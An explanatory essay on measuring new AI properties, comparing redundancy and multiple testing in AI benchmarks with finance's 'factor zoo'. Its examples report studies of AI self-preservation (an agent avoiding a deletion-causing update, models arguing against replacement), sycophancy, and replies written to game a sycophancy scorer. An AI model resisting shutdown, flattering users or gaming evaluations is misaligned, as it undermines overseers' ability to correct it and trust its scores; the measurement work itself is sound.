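# Redundant Measures and Multiple Testing in AI Capability and Propensity Benchmarks

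## What a claim to measure a new AI property says

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Early benchmarks tested narrow skills such as recognising objects in photographs. Later ones tested broad abilities like mathematical reasoning and software engineering, and many now test behaviour, such as whether a model flatters its users, resists shutdown or accepts correction. A team that builds a benchmark also names the property it hopes to measure. Readers will then assume that AI models have this property and that older benchmarks missed it. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and personality traits, has long had methods for checking such assumptions. So has finance, where researchers accumulated hundreds of "factors" that supposedly predicted stock returns.

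Self-preservation is a convenient example because two teams published tests of it in 2026. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaviour by which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. In each of the 142 scenarios, a simulated human leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. In one, an agent working as a research assistant learns that stopping for a security update will permanently delete it, and that nobody is likely to notice if it carries on. Other language models then rate the agent's conduct, and fixed rules check the log of its actions for the step the human needed. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

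*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave each model the same comparison between an installed system and a slightly better replacement twice, first with the model as the installed system and then as the replacement. It measured how often the model argued for itself in both roles. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 77.7% across 23 models.

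*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader version of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Several tests for sycophancy already existed, and most checked whether a model would go along with a mistaken statement. *Social Sycophancy* looked instead at personal advice, where there is often no correct answer, and counted behaviours that protect the user's self-image, such as offering emotional validation or accepting the premises of a question. The eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human advisers. Gemini-1.5-Flash scored as the least sycophantic of the eight, although an earlier study had found it the most sycophantic. Social sycophancy may be a separate property, or one of the two tests may measure something else, but one model's change in rank is too little evidence to decide.

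Researchers also give abilities new names. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harder Than the Task* that "organizational task difficulty" (finding the colleague who holds the information, getting the right approval) is a distinct dimension of AI capability. They base this on organization theory and a survey of what existing benchmarks cover. To establish that it is distinct, they would need scores showing that some models do well on ordinary tasks and badly on organizational ones.

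A claim to measure a new AI property can be wrong in two ways. The property may not be real, meaning that models don't differ in the way its name suggests, or it may not be new, because existing benchmarks already capture it. A carefully built arithmetic test measures something real, but it is unlikely to measure anything new because so many arithmetic tests already exist.

### Constructs, scores and correlations

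Psychometricians distinguish a test's score from its construct, the property the test aims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a task, a metric and the phenomenon that the two together represent. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon, or construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the construct. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, but do not much care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

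A construct may be a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, or disposition, as what it tends to do. Solving equations is a capability, while flattery is a propensity, since nearly any model can flatter a user and what matters is how often it does so when it could do otherwise. Performance can depend on both, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of performance improve when propensities are added to capabilities as inputs. Romero and colleagues describe one such gain on benchmarks where the passage provided contains no answer to half the questions. The gain came from including a model's tendency to answer without the necessary information.

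Researchers usually arrange results in a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Model | Mathematics (% correct) | Coding (% correct) | Science (% correct) | Flattery (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 81 | 78 | 12 |
| B | 85 | 84 | 70 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 62 | 66 | 20 |
| D | 55 | 48 | 51 | 41 |
| E | 38 | 40 | 33 | 30 |

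Mathematics, coding and science are capabilities here, and flattery is a propensity. Real matrices are larger and have many missing scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, only 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

A correlation measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. The calculation multiplies each model's distances above or below the two column averages, then adds up the products over all models. Dividing by the overall spread of the two columns keeps the result between −1 and +1: r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²). At +1 the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. In the table, mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.97, and mathematics and flattery have a correlation of −0.50.

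Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, replacing each score with the model's rank in its column. If there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Models A and B swap ranks between mathematics and coding, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Mathematics and science put the five models in the same order, so ρ is exactly 1, and anyone who wanted only a ranking could drop one of the two. Rank correlation suits benchmarks because their scales are rarely comparable and one extreme score cannot dominate the result. In Zhu's complete matrix, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated.

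The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two columns had no relation. With five models, the flattery scores can fall in 120 different orders, and 54 of these produce a rank correlation with mathematics of at least 0.5 in either direction. The p-value for the observed −0.5 is therefore 54/120, or 0.45, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly half the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With so few models, even the correlation of 0.9 between mathematics and coding is not significant, because 10 of the 120 orders produce a correlation at least that strong in either direction, giving a p-value of 0.08. The p-value is not the probability that a finding is wrong, which also depends on how plausible the finding was beforehand.

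### How many benchmarks there are, and on what evidence

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest review of how well benchmarks measure what they are named for. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is generous, because an article could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The most relevant figure for whether a benchmark was new is the 35.2% of articles that compared theirs with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Classifying the articles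 took judgement, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but errors of a few percentage points would not change the overall findings.

The case for safety benchmarks is, if anything, weaker. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only known risks defined in advance, 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and 89% rely on a fixed dataset. Only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy of a proxy" because a set of prompts stands in for safety, and a number then stands in for the model's responses to those prompts. Halving a toxicity score therefore need not halve the harm to users.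 They present their counts more as signs of a trend than as exact measurements.

Sources differ on whether the number of new benchmarks per year is still growing. Barres and colleagues list 522 prominent benchmarks, of which 129 date from 2026 and 49 from before 2023, but their list draws partly on leaderboards as they stood in October 2026, so it will lean towards recent work. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, with a peak of 57 in 2023 followed by two years of decline. Both totals are large, and few people have checked the benchmarks for duplicates. In physical AI, which deals with robots and the physical world, *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) observes that every new benchmark is introduced on the premise that it measures something the others do not, and that "this premise is not checked".

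### Three ways a new name can fail

The effect may be due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in a sample of seven models. Models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The original correlation was not statistically significant, because with seven models a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 before p falls below 0.05. But a researcher who tests enough pairs of benchmarks will eventually find a correlation above that threshold by chance.

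The second kind of failure is relabelling, where the benchmark measures a real property that already had a name. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have written about self-preservation under the names shutdown resistance, agentic misalignment and survive-at-all-costs behaviour, and they bring all of these under one definition. Finer distinctions are harder to judge. Romero and colleagues' battery has 28 propensities, including "power" (treating status and control as desirable ends) and "need for power" (seeking personal impact or control). They separate the two because psychologists do so for humans, but say that the distinction remains unproven for AI. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) places twelve models on a scale of compliance with users' instructions. A model that gives way whenever a user objects might count as compliant, open to correction or sycophantic, and testing whether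 these are separate properties would require scoring the same models on all three. A benchmark for a newly named property can also be measuring general capability, which Wang and colleagues note can be mistaken for progress in safety.

Some scores measure something other than what their name suggests. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, examined ELEPHANT, the sycophancy test that Cheng and colleagues built. For each of 50 requests for advice, they had a model write two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply ended with the conclusion the facts supported, and the other took the user's side. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones, so it was responding to warmth. Its scorer for accepting the user's framing did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones,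 but in a second experiment with more varied replies it flagged at least 70% of each kind of sound reply. Pulipaka and colleagues were presenting a rival test, and they do not claim that ELEPHANT misdetects the features it looks for. Cheng and colleagues also compared models with human advisers and did not treat every warm sentence as a fault. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a model can be warmer than people without being more sycophantic.

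Claims to measure self-preservation have faced a similar doubt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and concludes that their evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation, in which a system stays on to pursue some goal, from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios' design. In one study, harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so a model that was merely solving the scenario as a puzzle would have looked as though it were protecting itself.

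Each failure needs its own test. If a hundred teams each reworded one sound mathematics benchmark and published it under a new name, strong models would beat weak ones by a wide margin on every version. All hundred would easily pass a significance test, but ninety-nine would add nothing. Comparing each new column with the old ones would expose the copies but not chance results, because a column of random numbers, given enough models, correlates with almost nothing and so looks original. Both tests could also miss a score that tracked reply length but was published as a measure of honesty, since it could be stable and unlike every other column. Exposing it requires evidence from outside the matrix, such as Pulipaka and colleagues' paired replies, which differ only in the property a score is named after.

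### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmarks to choose between models and to decide what to train for. If a score doesn't measure the property it is named for, training towards it can make a model worse. Pulipaka and colleagues showed what this might look like by having a model write 200 replies designed to do well on ELEPHANT. The validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of them, close to the best possible result, but 56.5% failed a separate check on whether the reply properly acknowledged what the user had shared. One reply to a person grieving a sudden death in the family consisted of instructions about whose emails to leave alone. A misnamed score can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on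 the headline metric, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they tested.

Zhu argues that a benchmark should get its own leaderboard column only if it measures something that a single overall score does not. Otherwise, a buyer who sees a model ahead in four columns may be counting one advantage four times. If a model lacks the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure, the consequences can be much worse than a bad purchase. Kearns gives the example of harm to patients when a medical system is deployed too early.

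A long list of benchmarks can falsely reassure regulators while leaving out important properties. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the accompanying Code of Practice calls for high scientific and technical rigour. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks against the capabilities and propensities of concern under the Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. None dealt with evading human oversight or with self-replication. Tests like that of Zhang and colleagues have since begun to fill this gap, so it is now more important to know whether they measure what their names suggest. A regulator who accepts a mislabelled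 test of self-preservation may stop checking for self-preservation itself.

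## What finance learned from its surplus of return factors

Financial economists had too many named properties long before AI researchers did. A return factor is a characteristic of companies, or a portfolio built from one, that supposedly explains why some stocks earn more than others. The best-known example, called value, compares cheap stocks with expensive ones. An investor divides each company's book value (the assets minus the debts in its accounts) by its market value, and a stock with a high ratio counts as cheap. Each month the investor buys the cheapest third of stocks and sells short the most expensive third, which means borrowing those shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the cheap third gains 1.1% in a month and the expensive third gains 0.7%, the value factor has returned 0.4%.

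Researchers can't judge a factor from one good month, so they average its returns over many months and calculate a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error: t = r̄ / (s/√T), where s is the standard deviation of the monthly returns and T is the number of months. Suppose the value factor averages 0.4% a month over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 3%. Its t-statistic is 0.4 / (3/√240), or 2.07, just above the 1.96 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. With the same average and standard deviation, a t-statistic of 3 would require about 42 years of data.

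A factor might also earn money simply because its stocks rise and fall more than the market does. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a theory from the 1960s, holds that only this sensitivity to the market should earn a stock a higher return. Researchers therefore often regress a factor's return on the market's, f = α + βr + ε, and test the intercept α (alpha), which is the average return left after removing the market's part.

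### How the literature reached 316 factors

The CAPM has one factor, the market. By 2011 there were so many others that the economist John Cochrane called them a "factor zoo" in his presidential address to the American Finance Association, as Digital AI Finance's *The Factor Zoo and the Replication Crisis* recounts. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 factors in 313 papers for *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, a 2014 working paper published in a journal in 2016. They included papers that proposed a new factor and left out the hundreds that only retested the CAPM in other markets or periods. Their list ranges from price-earnings ratios to political campaign contributions, and it counts near-duplicates separately. For instance, it includes two teams' indices of how hard companies find it to raise money, although Harvey and his co-authors thought the two were likely to be highly correlated.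 The number of distinct factors could therefore be far lower than 316.

The count is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out the factors that researchers tried and abandoned, which are rarely published. Replications are rarely published in finance either, so researchers have more reason to propose a new factor than to check an old one.

If researchers test 1,000 worthless factors, about 50 will have t-statistics beyond 1.96 by luck. If journals publish only those 50, readers will see 50 significant results and no failures. Harvey and colleagues responded by tying the required t-statistic to the number of earlier tests. They calculated this threshold for each year from 1967, when the first empirical tests appeared, and projected it to 2032. They used standard corrections for multiple testing and allowed for correlations between tests and for unreported tests. They concluded that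 a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0, which only about three in 1,000 worthless factors would reach. They would accept a lower t-statistic for a factor derived from theory, though still one above 2.0.

They also argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are "likely false". The published version bases this conclusion on 296 factors that were originally reported as significant. Under the strictest of four corrections, 158 of them (53%) were no longer significant. The other three corrections each eliminated less than half, and the most lenient eliminated only 80 (27%).

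### What happened when others repeated the tests

The largest replication seemed to confirm the pessimists' view. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 published anomalies (return patterns that the standard theory does not explain) and tested them all in the same way. Microcaps, the smallest companies on the market, can dominate an average that gives every company equal weight, although they are costly to trade and hold little of the market's wealth. To limit their influence, the researchers weighted each company by its market value and set the boundaries between portfolios using only stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, where companies tend to be larger. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the data began as early as 1967 and ran through 2016.

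In these tests, 65% of the anomalies failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a threshold adjusted for multiple testing. Among the 106 anomalies involving trading frictions, such as trading volume and liquidity, 96% failed to reach even the lower threshold. But the 452 anomalies came from only 202 underlying signals, because Hou and his co-authors counted a signal again if they tested it with a holding period of six or twelve months instead of one.

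McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked how published factors performed after the original studies' data ended. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Traders could not yet have read the published papers during the first period, so the 26% decline mostly reflects luck and selective reporting in the original results, although luck's share would be smaller if some traders had seen early drafts. The further decline after publication is consistent with traders buying the recommended stocks, pushing up their prices and using up the profit. Harvey and colleagues suspected that the true decline was larger, because a 2014 draft by McLean and Pontiff had dropped 10 of its 82 factors after failing to reproduce the original results.

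Chen and Zimmermann (2017), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used a different method to estimate how much of the decline in returns was due to luck. The t-statistics of the 172 predictors they replicated varied too widely for noise alone to explain. Adjusting for publication bias lowered the reported returns by only 13%, too little to account for how far returns later fell. This suggests that most of the decline came from changes in the market and that the original findings were largely sound.

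### The case that most factors are real

In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) tried to overturn the pessimists' conclusion using 153 factors from 93 countries. They started from Hou, Xue and Zhang's result and changed one thing at a time. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, but the three published their data and code.

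| Change to the test | Share of US factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that were not significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

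The correction for multiple testing, which had dominated the debate, lowers the replication rate by only seven percentage points. Testing alpha instead of the raw return adds 21 points, and the longer sample, extra factors and different portfolio construction together add another 21. Testing alpha is defensible because some factors aren't expected to have a high raw return. One theory predicts that a factor built by buying stocks with low sensitivity to the market will have a raw return near zero and a positive alpha. Hou, Xue and Zhang test raw returns, so they would count such a factor as a failure even if it behaved as the theory predicts.

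The Bayesian model in the last row also explains how having many similar factors can be good news. It starts from the sceptical assumption that a factor's true alpha is probably near zero, with a typical departure of τ. If T years of data give an estimate α̂, the model's forecast is κα̂, where κ = 1 / (1 + σ²/(τ²T)) and σ is the volatility of the factor's yearly returns. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, ten years of data show an alpha of 10% and the sceptical assumption carries as much weight as the data, so κ is one half and the forecast is 5%. If alpha is exactly 5% over the next ten years, the forecast was right, even though a comparison of the two decades would show that alpha had halved. Someone who believes in the factor should therefore expect some decline after publication.

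The forecast can rise if a second measure of cheapness, perhaps price relative to earnings, has also shown an alpha of 10%. If both measures capture the same investment idea and so have the same true alpha, the formula becomes κ = 1 / (1 + (σ²/(τ²T)) × (1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the random parts of the two return series. With a correlation of 0, luck is unlikely to have raised both alphas at once, so κ rises to two thirds and the forecast to 6.7%. With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast is 5.7%. With a correlation of 1, the second factor is a copy of the first and the forecast stays at 5%.

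Each additional factor of the same kind adds less precision than the last. If ρ is the correlation between every pair, the average of N factors is as precise as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) unrelated ones. Jensen and his co-authors set the correlation between factors on the same theme at 0.58 in a simulation based on their data. At that correlation, ten factors give as much precision as about 1.6 unrelated ones, and a hundred give only as much as 1.7.

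In the full model, each factor's alpha has a part shared with its theme and a part of its own. Related factors can therefore have different alphas, and weak results for some can also lower the estimate for a strong one. On US data alone, a factor built from the yearly change in companies' book value had an expected alpha of 0.22% a month. The factor had done worse abroad, and adding the foreign data lowered the estimate to 0.13% and narrowed its uncertainty.

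The three economists removed the market's effect from the factors' returns, then grouped factors whose remaining returns moved together. They chose the number of groups by inspecting the result, settling on 13 themes, including value, momentum (stocks that have recently outperformed tend to keep doing so) and quality. In 11 of the 13 themes, more than half of the factors replicated.

Pooling could mislead, however, if researchers published only the factors in each theme that had lucky results. The published factors would then all be biased in the same direction, and the model could count that bias as evidence. Jensen and his co-authors tested for this by making a more conservative assumption about how many large alphas exist, using Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own estimates of the missing factors. The replication rate fell only to 81.5%, and to 79.8% under a harsher assumption.

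Data from outside the original studies are more persuasive, since selective publication cannot have shaped them. Of the US factors that were significant in the original studies, 83% also had positive returns in the years before the original data began, and the same share did in later years. Each extra percentage point of alpha in the original sample went with an extra 0.57 points in the earlier years and 0.26 in the later ones. With no data mining and no trading on the results, the model would predict about 0.9. The figure for the earlier years is lower even though nobody could have been trading on unpublished research, which suggests some data mining. The figure for the later years is lower still, which may be because traders also competed the profits away, though markets may have changed for other reasons.

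Strict hurdles can also make investors miss profitable factors. Jensen and colleagues tracked the factors that passed their model but failed a correction favoured by Harvey, Liu and Zhu. In the US, these factors earned an alpha of 0.35% a month outside the original samples, with a t-statistic of 5.1. Harvey and Liu's *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) proposes setting the hurdle by weighing missed discoveries against false ones.

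### When "insignificant" is taken to mean "false"

A real factor can fail a significance test, particularly a strict one. The value factor in this section's example, with a t-statistic of 2.07, would miss the 3.0 hurdle even if its true return were exactly 0.4% a month. Yet Harvey and colleagues write that "the typical null hypothesis is that a factor is not significant". A null hypothesis is normally a statement about the world, such as that a factor's true average return is zero, while significance describes the result of a test. The count of 158 false discoveries depends on treating the two as the same, which classifies every factor that misses the hurdle as false.

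Their statistical model of the literature implies a much smaller number. Chen (2025), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?*, re-examines its baseline version, in which 44% of all factors researchers tried, published or not, are false. A false factor has a 5% chance of passing 1.96, and a true factor has about a 42% chance, given the strengths the model assumes. The false share of the factors that pass is then 0.44 × 0.05 / (0.44 × 0.05 + 0.56 × 0.42), or about 9%. This share is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected proportion of false positives among results declared significant.

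Researchers can also bound the FDR without assuming anything about what journals leave out. They can have a computer build portfolios from every combination of accounting figures and keep all the results. Of some 29,000 portfolios made this way, about a third had t-statistics beyond 2. If all of them were worthless, only 5% would pass that threshold, so luck can explain at most 5/33, or 15%, of the significant ones. Chen argues that experts who choose their factors with some thought should do at least as well as a computer that tries everything. But the bound depends on how the portfolios treat small companies. When they weight companies by market value, only 10.7% have raw returns with t-statistics beyond 2, and the bound rises to 47%.

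Chen then asks whether the hurdle needs to rise at all. If researchers test only 1,000 false factors, 50 pass 1.96 and every discovery is false. If they also test 1,000 true factors and 950 pass, the same 50 false ones make up only 5% of the 1,000 discoveries. A field that runs many tests can therefore have a low FDR as easily as a high one. To hold the FDR at 5%, researchers must raise the hurdle above 1.96 only if, among all factors tried, published or not, the share that are false exceeds the share whose t-statistics pass 1.96.

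The number of unpublished tests greatly affects the hurdle but has little effect on the results that can be observed. Chen took the same baseline model and changed the share of false factors from 44% to zero. The hurdle for a 5% FDR fell from 2.27 to 0, but the predicted t-statistics barely changed above 2.57, the range in which nearly all results are published. When he re-estimated a similar model on resampled data from 183 published predictors, the share of false factors ranged from 0 to 70% and the correct hurdle from 0 to 3.0. Statisticians call such a quantity weakly identified, because very different values fit the available data almost equally well. Harvey, Liu and Zhu's hurdle of 3.0 is at the top of that range, so the data are consistent with it but don't establish it.

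The published factors in Harvey, Liu and Zhu's data had an average t-statistic of about 4. Under their model, a true factor is about 280 times as likely as a false one to produce a t-statistic of 4. Chen estimates with 95% confidence that at most 22% of published predictors are false.

Pessimists can reply with a proof in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) that the FDR cannot be identified from the original samples' test statistics alone when researchers search through many results and select what to report. Chen's model lets journals filter the results but assumes that researchers test each factor only once. A researcher who tries 100 unrelated worthless versions of a factor and reports the best one will have a t-statistic above 2.7 about half the time. The best t-statistic would exceed 4 in only about 0.6% of such searches, but in about 6% of searches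 through 1,000 versions. Nobody knows how much searching took place. However, the proof does not apply to returns from before and after the original studies, and those returns support the view that most published factors are real, though weaker than first reported.

### Mostly true and still redundant

Real factors may still largely duplicate one another. In *Factors or Fake?*, Chib, Xiao and Zhao (2025) examined which of the 153 factors that Jensen and his co-authors had defended a small set of standard factors could explain. A factor is "spanned" if a combination of the others accounts for its average return, so that it adds nothing to what an investor could earn from them. They tested each factor alongside six standard ones, then tested the survivors in pairs, triplets and larger groups, and classified 132 of the 153 as spanned in total.

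Chib and his co-authors require evidence before they call a factor redundant. Most researchers instead assume that a factor is redundant until a significant alpha shows otherwise, so a weak test leaves many factors looking redundant by default. Chib and his co-authors accept some false findings of redundancy, but even if 20% were false, which they give as an example of an acceptable rate, more than 100 factors would still be redundant.

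They call the spanned factors "fake", which can mislead readers in the same way as "false". Two measures of cheapness can both predict returns even if each makes the other redundant. Their results are compatible with Jensen's because the two teams tested the same factors for different things. Hou and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2017, in an earlier draft of *Replicating Anomalies*. Of the 161 anomalies that survived their first round of tests, 115 had no significant alpha under a model with a few standard factors.

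The average correlation between factors is a poor guide to how many of them a literature could do without. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that predictors are only weakly correlated, which at least three large reviews support. Many factors can still be redundant, because most pairs come from different themes. In Jensen's simulation, which has 13 themes of ten factors each, only 7% of all possible pairs share a theme, and factors from different themes have a correlation of just 0.02. The typical correlation is therefore close to zero, even though every factor is closely related to nine others. Spanning also concerns average returns. A factor may move largely on its own from month to month, yet the standard factors may still explain all of its average return.

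### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Some of these economists' conclusions depend on features of the stock market that AI evaluation lacks. Their warning about redundancy carries over most easily, because anyone with a score matrix can check whether one column repeats the others without knowing what any of them measures. AI benchmarks may be even more repetitive than factors, though the available figures aren't directly comparable. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, while Jensen and his co-authors used 0.58 for factors on the same theme, calculated after removing the market's effect. Removing general capability from the benchmark scores would be the equivalent step, and it might lower the 0.79 considerably.

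The argument for pooling also applies to AI benchmarks. If several tests of self-preservation rank models in the same order, it is more likely that they measure a real property and less likely that any one of them measures a new one. Their agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Tests that use the same language model as a judge, or share scenarios, may agree because they have the same flaw.

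The biggest difference between finance and AI benchmarking is that finance has an agreed outcome. Every return factor is supposed to predict returns, and anyone can look up whether it did, so a "false" factor is one whose true alpha is zero. Most AI benchmarks have no equivalent. A coding benchmark can be checked against whether programmers accept a model's code. A self-preservation score would need to be checked against how models behave when someone actually tries to shut them down and they are able to resist, and few such cases are on record. Without an outside outcome to check against, a t-statistic of 3, or even 30, shows only that models' scores differ reliably.

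Finance also has far more data. US stock returns go back to 1926, and Jensen and his co-authors required at least 60 months of data for each country's version of a factor. A benchmark yields one score per model, often for only a few dozen models. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models for self-preservation. With that many, the correlation between two benchmarks must reach 0.64 to produce a t-statistic of 3, while with 100 models 0.29 would be enough. These calculations assume that models are independent, but many share a developer, training data or an ancestor, so the real thresholds are higher. An economist who doubts a factor can also test it in another country, but models from different companies may have learned from much the same text.

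Researchers can't see unpublished failures in either finance or AI, but in AI they can also infer less about them from published results. Chen could study the t-statistics of published factors, whereas most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results without statistical tests. A benchmark's creators can also try several prompts, scoring rules and sets of models before choosing one combination, much as an economist can try several versions of a factor. Finance's t-statistic cutoff of 3.0 would therefore be arbitrary for AI. It came from a particular history of tests, and the data barely supported it even in finance.

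Publication changes behaviour in both fields. Traders who act on a published factor compete away its measured returns, while developers who train towards a published benchmark raise its scores. Higher scores may reflect real improvement, which is the goal with a mathematics benchmark, or they may mean that models have learned little beyond the test, as with the replies that Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write to score well on a sycophancy benchmark. Economists can see a factor's decline in its returns, but rising benchmark scores can look like progress even when the benchmark has stopped measuring its construct.

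AI researchers can nevertheless borrow one of the economists' checks. Jensen and his co-authors looked at returns from before each study's data began, which no reader of the study could have influenced. A benchmark's creators can run it on models released before it existed. Those models cannot have been trained on it, unless its questions came from older public material. If the benchmark's scores correlate with related measures among older models but not among newer ones, training towards the test is a likely cause. Older models are also weaker, so the comparison works best between models of similar general capability.

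## Counting the tests and the independent models

The finance hurdle of 3.0 was based on the number of return factors that economists had tested, so an assessor of AI benchmarks has to make a new count, covering both the tests and the independent models. A team that runs more tests is more likely to get a significant result by chance. With fewer independent models, a correlation also has to be larger before chance becomes a poor explanation for it.

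### Which tests belong to the family

A family of tests is the set of tests over which researchers control an error rate, and it grows quickly when they test combinations of factors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts. Comparing all 40 combinations with one another takes 780 tests. If all 40 were equally good, about 39 of those tests would still have p-values below 0.05. Combining personal attributes also produces many subgroups to test. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models treat some combinations of attributes, such as caste and gender, in a special way. It describes imaginary people by six attributes, which gives 738 pairs of attribute values to test in every model.

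Much of the searching does not appear in the published paper. Suppose a team wants to show that larger models are more stubborn. It tries four prompts, three metrics, two judges (language models that grade the answers) and three selections of models, which makes 72 versions of one test. If the versions were independent and stubbornness were unrelated to model size, at least one version would give a p-value below 0.05 in 97% of such searches. Real versions overlap, so the true figure is lower. But if the paper reports only the version that worked, readers can't correct for the others.

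A workable rule is to count every test that the team would have reported as support for its claim if the result had been favourable, including tests with prompts or metrics it later abandoned. Fixing the count in advance makes it easy to check, which is why *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to choose their metrics before they see any results.

Even with a fixed list of tests, researchers must decide which ones to count. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) declared a family of 24 tests, two of which proved impossible to run, and kept 24 as the divisor, as if the missing tests had failed. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) instead dropped comparisons in which fewer than 20 matched cases came out differently under the two conditions, on the grounds that these were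 too few to detect a plausible effect. This cut 1,758 comparisons to 930, of which 452 were significant after correction. Dropping them is defensible because the number of differing cases doesn't indicate which condition came out ahead. It would be much less defensible if the researchers had chosen the cutoff of 20 after looking at the results.

Tests that only help select questions, and support no claim about the models being evaluated, can stay out of the count. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) checked whether models' preferences are coherent using "ladders" of seven statements, ordered from least to most desirable. To select the ladders, they first had a judge model examine the six steps of each of 146 ladders, ten times per step, and ran binomial tests on its verdicts. Those tests don't count, but they would if the researchers had kept the ladders on which the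 evaluated models looked incoherent.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Let m be the number of tests in the family and α the error rate that researchers will tolerate, usually 0.05.

Bonferroni's correction has a single step, in which a p-value passes if it is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. Each test of a non-existent effect has at most an α/m chance of passing, and there are at most m such tests, so the probability that any of them passes is at most α.

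Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is slightly more generous:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
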